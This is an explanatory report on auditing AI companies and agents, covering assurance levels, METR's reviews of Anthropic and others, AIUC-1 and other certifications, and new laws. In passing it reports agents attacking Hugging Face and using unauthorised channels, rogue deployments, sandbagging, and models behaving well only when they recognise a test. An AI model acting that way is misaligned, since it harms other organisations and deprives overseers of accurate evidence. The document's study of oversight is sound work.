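Copies of an agent with planted faults show what a tester misses, but only in the agent the vendor hands over. They can't show whether the vendor really reruns its tests before changing the agent's instructions, or whether other customers have already reported the same mistake to the company behind model X. To find out, someone would have to read internal records and question staff.

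Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most evaluators of the most capable models have only black-box access, usually under contracts whose terms are rarely public. They want outside auditors to read a developer's confidential records and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do.

### What only an insider can see

Companies use some models only in-house. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an unreleased research model, so customers could not test it. Incident files can also reveal problems early. Those agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

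Training records show what a company taught a model and how much computing power the training used. They could also show whether the company rewarded the model for writing reasoning that looked acceptable. If it did, that reasoning would be much weaker evidence of the model's motives. Staff can describe how the company makes decisions in practice. Meeting notes and decision logs might show that a manager released a model over a safety reviewer's objection, even though the written policy required the reviewer's consent.

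An insider can also compare a company's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

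The public sentence may well have been true, but most readers would have guessed a lower number from it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. It also concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

### Four levels of assurance

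An auditor who spends three weeks prompting a model can't be as confident as one who spends three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit supports. The costs are loose estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026 that assume heavy investment.

| Level | Length | Access | Rough cost | When feasible |
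|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, its written reasoning, some private documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, incident and decision records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, any record, all relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
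| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus computing hardware and unannounced visits | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, switches safety filters on and off, and interviews a few key people. The auditor would typically conclude that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit can detect abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. But the auditor mostly relies on the company's statements for everything else, and would miss an undisclosed model or a written procedure that staff don't follow.

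At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks statistically that the deployed model is the audited one. The auditor also looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and compares release checklists with what staff remember. The auditor might conclude that the company's test results were reproducible and that the company followed its release procedure for this model. An audit at this level can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor assumes that the sampled records are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

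That assumption matters because samples easily miss rare events. Suppose a company made 50 release decisions last year and overrode its policy in two of them. If the auditor reads ten decisions chosen at random,

chance of missing both = (40/50) × (39/49) ≈ 0.64

The auditor would need to read 39 of the 50 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one override. If the company chooses which ten the auditor reads, the calculation doesn't apply, and the auditor may learn very little.

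An AAL-3 auditor can examine any system or decision and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. The auditor also does compute accounting, which means checking the company's records of its chips against the work they supposedly did. If the chips ran for ten million hours in a month but the recorded jobs add up to only seven million, the auditor asks about the other three million. The auditor might conclude, for example, that the company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. This level should catch most concealment, but several people working together could still defeat it by tampering with the monitoring software.

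AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Several independent teams inspect it, chips sign reports of what they ran, and technicians take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power. An auditor could then confirm that the company had kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous abilities, even if it had tried to evade them. The remaining risks are a trick that nobody has thought of and an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, and an appointment agent doesn't need this level of assurance.

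Even an AAL-1 audit probably costs more than the clinics' whole agent. It makes more sense for the company that owns model X, because thousands of customers could rely on it.

### How a sound audit can mislead

An audit can be accurate about everything it covers and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

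One mistake is to judge a company by a single system. A developer may also run research models, previews for business partners, versions customised for one client, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A good report on the public version of model X reveals little about any of these, and the auditor may have chosen that version because it was the easiest to examine.

The system may also change after the audit, as Claude Code did in March and April 2026. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding should list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change. A certificate for the clinics' agent could name version 14 of the instructions and lapse when version 15 replaces it. But a certificate that lapsed with every spelling correction would be useless, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change should be to make a certificate lapse.

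A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when an agent's software splits it into harmless-looking steps. Something similar could happen at the clinics without any harmful request. Suppose the calendar records a moved appointment as a cancellation followed by a new booking, and the payment system refunds the fee for every cancellation. Both work as designed, but Ruth gets $50 back each time she moves her appointment. An auditor who tested the two systems separately would pass both. Conversely, strong controls can make a whole system acceptable even if its model is risky.

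The last error is to infer that a company is secure because its product is. A company may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring but keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded research server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. The clinics' vendor could have the same problem on a smaller scale if its chat service is well protected but an engineer keeps real patient conversations on a laptop for testing.

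The proposed remedy is to audit the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. This is sensible, but it makes audits slower and more expensive. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that combining so many kinds of evidence into one judgment still needs research.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In the main trial of inside access so far, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between February 16 and March 16. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

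Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each company also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential details could be published, and METR wrote the public report.

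METR organised the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

The attack on Hugging Face in July fits that conclusion fairly well. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so they weren't strictly a rogue deployment, but they attacked another company without OpenAI's knowledge.

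The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. But companies could redact or anonymise their own private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave the trial silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

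METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so the report can't help a buyer judge which of the four is safest. The Frontier Risk Report states that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, though it may still be the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind to date, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says.

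Inside access has also allowed more specialised tests. According to METR's *Updates*, outside researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic and three at OpenAI testing how each company monitors its internal agents, and found new vulnerabilities at both.

### Forecasts and events

The forecast that AAL-1 was already possible in January 2026 was correct, because audits at that level had taken place by then. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first. For that review, Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts of its argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage.

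Later reviews show that an evaluator with such access can disagree with the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its finding that an Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

The terms still varied widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) covered another part of Anthropic's August report and was based only on the company's internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, and did neither. That is reassuring about this review, but readers never hear about reviews that a company vetoes.

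Anthropic changed its arrangement with METR in the same month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get "employee-like access". A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, gives the team's size as six. The team members have company computers and desks, and can use internal tools about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto the publication of the team's risk analysis. METR has also published its own proposal for telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI.

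The closest thing to a published AAL-2 audit is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared in November and assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

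METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Using Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, METR estimated the rate at 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities.

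The length of the work, the interviews and the data on computing power all match AAL-2. The scope was narrower, though, because METR studied the pace of research, not whether the company followed its safety policies. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

The forecast for AAL-2 was somewhat optimistic. By December 2026, one company had allowed something close to AAL-2 on one question and had just begun a broader arrangement that might go further. AAL-3 looks unlikely by early 2027 because it would require access to every model and decision, several accredited auditors on contracts lasting years, and payment from someone other than the company. Giving auditors space in the company's offices does not settle who pays them or how they stay honest.

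### Access for testing a single model

Most outside evaluators are testing one model, often just before its release, rather than auditing a company. They need to know what they will be allowed to do with the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels for this purpose.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
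|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and replies, sometimes with written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as token probabilities | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: all internals, and permission to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

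Extra access can, for example, let testers see token probabilities. Suppose a model would answer "yes" to a forbidden question once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester would need about 3/0.0001 = 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a "yes", while a grey-box tester can read its probability after a single prompt. White-box access also helps testers find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

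Testers often lack time as well as access. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluation periods ranged from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, a tester can run existing tests but has little time to design new ones or find out why a result looks odd. A report is therefore hard to interpret if it omits how long the tester had.

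### Secrecy

Companies object to letting outsiders in mainly because of secrecy, security and delay. On secrecy, Anthropic says some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works with several developers might accidentally pass on know-how. Even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design.

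Most simply, auditors can read sensitive material on the company's premises or on monitored company computers. Firms considering a merger already do something similar with "clean teams", whose members see a rival's confidential records but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Evaluators can also limit who knows what among their own staff. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codenames.

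A second answer is to give the auditor the full report and the public a redacted one. METR (2026) read the unredacted text of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in its review. Readers can't see the redacted text, but they have an outside opinion on whether it matters.

This works less well when the company removes most of the evidence. In the November assessment, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted that evidence differently, but they can't check METR's interpretation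 without seeing it.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if evaluators rely on private evidence and their own judgment. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with settled rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The argument is strongest for open scientific questions like this one. It is much weaker for questions such as whether a company followed its release procedure, which a competent auditor can answer without publishing the procedure.

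For questions of that kind, the auditor may not need to see the records. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI tools could analyse or summarise material too sensitive to share. The auditor and the company would agree on a question, such as "How many releases went ahead after a safety reviewer objected?" An AI model would then search the records inside a protected environment, and only the answer would leave it.

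The questions need to be fixed in advance because short answers can reveal a lot. If an auditor could choose each yes-or-no question after seeing the last answer, 20 questions could single out one value among

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

possibilities, which is enough to work out a secret training budget fairly precisely. The auditor also has to trust the AI reader. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol, which tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was summarising, is a reason for caution. An auditor could add invented records with known problems and check that the tool finds them.

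The protected environment is at an early stage. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested its PySyft system with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. The tests evaluated only small systems that no customer used, and ran inside trusted execution environments on Nvidia H100 chips so that each side could keep its material private from the other.

### Security and delay

Every outsider with access is also another target for thieves. METR (2026) reports that it had two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses.

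Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators examine a model's internals through a controlled interface, so that the weights never leave the company's servers. The company can also give evaluators accounts that expire automatically, limit each person to the files they need, and record everything they open. These measures would have made METR's May incident less worrying, because there would have been less to steal from METR's own systems. But the same measures let the company watch what evaluators look at, which could help a dishonest company prepare for their next question. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the company can't observe.

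Delay is the most practical objection. A long evaluation can hold up a release, and engineers have to stop their own work to answer questions. Standard contract terms would shorten negotiations, and a single liaison at the company could handle most requests.

Separating the slow work from the release would save more time. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a shorter review, and software would continuously check for changes in settings. METR's Frontier Risk Report similarly assessed each company over a fixed period instead of waiting for a product launch.

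The clinics could ask their vendor for a small version of this. Once a year, someone they trust could spend a day at the vendor's office reading its incident file and comparing ten randomly chosen changes to the agent with the test results from the same week. Between visits, the vendor would only have to rerun the tests when it changed the agent's instructions, tools or model.

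## Certification schemes and laws

A vendor with hundreds of customers can't let each of them spend a day reading its incident file, so it is more likely to send them a document that an outside firm has already signed. In late 2026, a customer such as a clinic might receive a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or an AIUC-1 certificate. Of these, only the AIUC-1 certificate is about an agent, while the other two are about the company that sells it.

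### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, the procedures and settings that protect its systems and its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, and only licensed, independent accountants apply them (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). In a Type II report, the accountant tests whether the security controls worked over six to twelve months, according to the software vendor Fini.

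Such a report could show the clinics that the vendor promptly removed former employees' access to patient conversations. It wouldn't show how the agent treats patients, because the accountant doesn't have to send the agent any messages. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that risks specific to agents, such as instructions hidden in a message, fall outside SOC 2's scope. The AICPA is revising the criteria and will accept comments on its draft until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

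ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for a company's AI management system, which covers how the company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. Certification takes two audits. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes the first as one or two days of reading documents and meeting the people responsible. The second, usually four to twelve weeks later, tests whether the system works in practice. For example, if a vendor's rules require it to rerun its tests before changing an agent's instructions, an auditor might check whether staff had done so, but the certificate would not show whether the tests were any good.

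National accreditation bodies use a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, to decide which firms may issue accredited certificates. India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which requires a certifier to have an enforceable contract with each client and to keep responsibility for its own decisions to grant, refuse or suspend a certificate. The American accreditation body, ANAB, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba. The clinics can therefore ask which body accredited the certifier, and be more suspicious of a certificate from an unaccredited firm.

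### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. It aimed to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, covers the risks that SOC 2 leaves out.

The fullest account of the scheme is AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response includes the July 15 release of the standard, which has 51 active requirements: eight on data and privacy, ten on security, twelve on safety, four on reliability, fifteen on accountability and two on harm to society. Some requirements are optional, and others apply only to certain kinds of agent.

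Certification starts with scoping, in which the vendor names the product and lists what it includes. For the clinics' agent, the list would include model X, version 14 of the instructions, the calendar and the payment system. Certificates typically cover particular products, not the whole company, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, which sells customer-service agents and holds a certificate itself.

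An auditor then collects evidence. AIUC's filing gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, which is very close to the clinics' case. The auditor would look for settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, limits on the rate or size of payments, and records of each tool call. Approval by a person is only a supplemental control, so an agent could earn the certificate even if no person approves its refunds. The standard also lets the vendor choose the size of the limits. A cap of $200 on each refund might satisfy an auditor and still allow Ruth's two refunds of $150.

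AIUC itself tests the agent for harmful replies, replies outside the agent's job, invented facts and unsafe tool calls. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios, though a clean result would mean much less if most of them were variants of a few templates.

The standard's examples of replies outside an agent's job include healthcare advice, so a test might catch the clinics' agent diagnosing a patient. But it might miss the agent offering an appointment next Thursday to someone with a tight chest, because that reply contains no medical advice. The standard also requires tests for other risks on the vendor's own list, so the clinics should check that the list includes missed emergencies. They should also check whether the vendor chose the optional requirement to flag high-risk replies for human review.

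After the vendor has fixed the problems found in testing, the auditor completes its report, and AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. Fin reports that AIUC gives the usual time as four to eight weeks on one page and five to ten weeks on another. The certificate is valid for 12 months if testing continues at least every three months. AIUC's filing confirms the quarterly tests and the annual reassessment.

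Quarterly tests can miss a problem that comes and goes. If a fault lasts *d* days and the tests are 91 days apart, then

chance that a test falls within the fault = d/91

for any fault shorter than 91 days. Claude Code's decline in 2026 lasted about six weeks, so a quarterly test would have had a 42/91, or 46%, chance of taking place during it. Even then, a test for dangerous tool calls would probably have passed an agent whose main faults were forgetfulness and worse code.

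KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, lists itself, Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as holders of the certification. It also joined the group of more than 250 corporate security leaders who help shape the standard. Customers' security staff have good reasons to want a strict standard, but a certified company has a reason to want requirements it can still meet next year.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes it as a SOC 2 examination paired with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly tests. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The package would be convenient for the clinics because it would cover both the vendor's security and its agent. However, "comprehensive"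 overstates its scope, because neither part certifies the management system that ISO/IEC 42001 covers. Whether the review is independent depends on how the clinics judge AIUC's several roles.

### Zeltser's questions and AIUC's answers

AIUC has more roles in its scheme than any one organisation has in the other two.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A company's controls over its information systems | A company's system for managing AI | A named agent and the controls around it |
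| Who writes the criteria | AICPA | International standards bodies | AIUC |
| Who examines | An accounting firm | A certification body | An auditor for the controls, AIUC for the tests |
| Who approves the examiner | State licensing boards | A national accreditation body | AIUC |
| Who signs the result | The accounting firm | The certification body | AIUC |

Zeltser asks about scope, the choice of auditor and AIUC's incentives. On scope, Zeltser objects that the standard doesn't define an agent. A vendor can therefore choose which of its products to call agents, which of those to submit, and which tools and data flows to include.

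AIUC's filing defines an agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can select and carry out actions with some autonomy. It distinguishes the agent from the "agentic system" around it, which includes the instructions, tools, permissions and human oversight. AIUC proposed these definitions for the Financial Stability Board's glossary, but its own list of requirements contains neither. AIUC also warns in the filing that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a particular use is properly set up, so the clinics would have to compare the certified configuration with their own. If AIUC tested the vendor's agent with a practice calendar and no payment tool, the clinics would learn very little from the certificate about how the agent handles refunds.

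The vendor also picks its auditor from the firms that AIUC has approved. Those firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser says that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Schellman was the first firm approved, and Sensiba (2026) announced its own full accreditation on November 4.

AIUC runs the attacks, so a vendor can't get easier ones by choosing a lenient auditor. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role as auditing operational controls, meaning policies, processes and governance. A lenient auditor could still accept weak evidence for those. In its filing, AIUC asks for openness about assessors' competence, independence and conflicts of interest, but it proposes no rule against vendors seeking out lenient auditors.

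Zeltser considers AIUC's incentives the most consequential issue. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance available through certification. Zeltser cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit rating agencies, which take payment from the companies they rate.

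AIUC may also help its clients pass. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a process in which AIUC's team works with the client to find and close gaps in its controls. Desai, of Schellman, argues that when an evaluator has helped design the controls under review, its objectivity "deserves scrutiny". Desai was writing about AI developers and evaluators in general, but the point applies here too. Such advice is useful to a vendor, but it gives the adviser a stake in finding that the gaps have been closed.

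In the filing, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says that banks should be able to use another framework or an equivalent method. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". AIUC's own scheme carries that risk. If its tests never include a patient with jaw pain, every clinic agent it certifies could mishandle such a patient, and a buyer comparing three certified agents would see no difference between them.

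Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and on harm to society. This is true of the two requirements on harm to society, under which the vendor must "implement or document" safeguards against misuse. But the safety requirements are more demanding. Three of them require outside tests at least every three months, so the clinics should ask for the latest results as well as the annual report.

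AIUC-1 can also discourage public documentation. Under one security requirement, companies must limit what they publish about model architectures, system configurations and performance, while keeping model cards and system documentation is optional. Limiting disclosure for security is reasonable, but a certified agent may have no more public documentation than an uncertified one.

### Insurance tied to certification

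AIUC addresses concerns about its incentives mainly through its insurance. *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with two of AIUC's founders, presents insurance as a way to align financial incentives with safety. If AIUC had to pay for damage caused by an agent it had certified, careless certification would cost it money.

The strength of this argument depends on how much of the damage AIUC pays for. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reports that companies meeting the standard get their policies through large partner insurers. Suppose AIUC earns *F* from certifying and insuring a weak agent, a claim of size *L* has probability *p*, and AIUC bears a share *s* of it. Then

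expected gain from certifying the weak agent = F − s × p × L

With invented figures of *F* = $40,000, *p* = 5% and *L* = $1 million, AIUC would expect to lose $10,000 if it paid the whole claim. If it paid a fifth and its partner insurers paid the rest, it would expect to gain $30,000. The partners would then have a stronger reason than AIUC to insist on strict tests. A damaged reputation would also hurt AIUC, but that is true of any certifier.

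Insurance also covers only losses that lead to claims. A clinic that refunds $50,000 to a fraudster will notice and claim, but a patient whom the agent reassured about her chest pain may never connect her later heart attack with the chat. A vendor can also hold a certificate without buying a policy, in which case AIUC faces no risk of a claim. The clinics should therefore ask the vendor who insures the agent, for how much, and whether the policy covers harm to patients.

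Some lawyers would replace certification with insurance. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises a leading set of proposals in which a state sets safety goals and licenses private verifiers, which then compete for developers' business. It argues that letting developers pick their own auditors creates a conflict of interest, and that the law should instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers lose their own money if they underestimate the risk. This gives insurers a better incentive to judge risk accurately than a flat fee gives auditors, at least for harms that courts can trace and price. Insurance would work less well for harms that are rare, hard to trace or larger than any insurer could pay for.

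### The White House accord and American laws

The American measures that deal with outside checks do not require any of the certificates described so far. They mostly concern the companies that make the most powerful models.

On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies. According to Desai, it calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to oversee the findings and the response. The accord doesn't define what makes an assessor qualified or independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore meet the commitment with either a long inspection by specialists or a narrow review by a firm that helped design its controls.

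Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their conflicts of interest and independent review of their work. Schellman sells accredited assessments and would gain from such rules, but the gap they would fill is real. Desai also warns that if an assessment costs too much, smaller developers such as the clinics' vendor won't be able to take part.

Three states passed laws on third-party audits in 2026, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The laws use similar language for quite different things.

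| Measure | What it provides for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Outside assessment of developers' risk controls | Voluntary commitment, released September 29, 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits of frontier developers, with rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing results | Enacted in 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations | Enacted in 2026; standards still to come |
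| California AB 1405 | A state register of AI auditors, and a ban on unregistered firms offering or conducting AI audits | Enacted in 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study that recommends how to license independent auditors | Enacted in 2026; a licensing bill could follow in early 2027 |

Only Illinois requires developers to have an audit. Its law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also requires them to publish a plan for catastrophic risks and update it every year. If the law covers the company behind model X, the clinics may eventually be able to read some of an auditor's findings. The audit would concern catastrophic risks, though, so it wouldn't cover double refunds.

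California's register could affect the clinics more directly, because it concerns auditors and not only the largest developers. A firm may have to register before it can audit their vendor's agent. It is less clear whether a consultant who spends a day comparing the vendor's changes with its test results is conducting an "AI audit", so the clinics would need legal advice. The clinics could use the register to identify an auditor, but not necessarily to judge whether the auditor is any good. The standards from SB 813 are supposed to help them judge that.

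Federal law does not yet require independent verification. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (June 2026), a discussion draft, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. By early December the main proposals were Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of frontier models. None would override stronger state laws, and Congress had not passed any of them.

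Illinois has in effect required audits whose methods are still under development. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. It also describes the assessment of AI systems as an open problem, because tests often fail to measure what assessors want to know and experts disagree about which risks matter most. The Illinois requirement may well speed up the development of better methods, but the first audits will probably vary a great deal in quality.

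### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is already law, but its assessment and logging duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also relies on outside assessment much less than people tend to assume.

Article 43 sets out two routes. In the first, called internal control, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, then signs a declaration that the system complies. In the second, a notified body examines them. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.

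Most Annex III uses go through internal control, without a notified body. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition. Their providers can choose between internal control and a notified body if they have fully applied the official European standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they must use a notified body.

AI built into regulated products goes through the assessment that the laws on those products require. For many products, such as most medical devices above the lowest risk class, that assessment involves a notified body.

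The clinics' agent probably doesn't have to follow either route unless it triages emergency patients, in which case the vendor would do the assessment itself. If the software also counted as a medical device, the law on devices could require a notified body to examine it. The vendor therefore has a reason to describe its product as a booking tool that asks about symptoms only incidentally. A European clinic should ask for the vendor's written position on whether the agent is a medical device, and compare it with what the agent asks patients.

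Under either route, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. The Act exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and documented in the first assessment. A vendor that changes its agent's instructions every two weeks will therefore want to describe those changes broadly in the first assessment. If the vendor assesses itself, no outsider can object that the description is too broad.

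## Whether verifiers report truthfully, and how to build a service that does

When a vendor chooses and pays its own auditor, as most of the voluntary schemes allow, the auditor knows that a harsh report may lose it the next contract. There is little data on how often AI auditors soften their findings for this reason, but much better data on factory inspections and website seals. New York City has also tried compulsory audits of hiring software.

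### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire an outside auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state's pollution board. By 2009 the board, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers and the board tried different rules on 473 factories over two years.

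They picked about half the factories at random for the new rules, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not replace the auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) for each audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
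- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To judge accuracy, the researchers calculated an error for each pollutant and averaged the errors:

error = (auditor's reading − engineers' reading) / (standard deviation of the engineers' readings)

The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

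Under the old rules, about 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. For soot and dust, auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the engineers found 59%. The auditors placed 73% of factories just below the limit, where a false reading attracts little attention, but the engineers found only 19% there.

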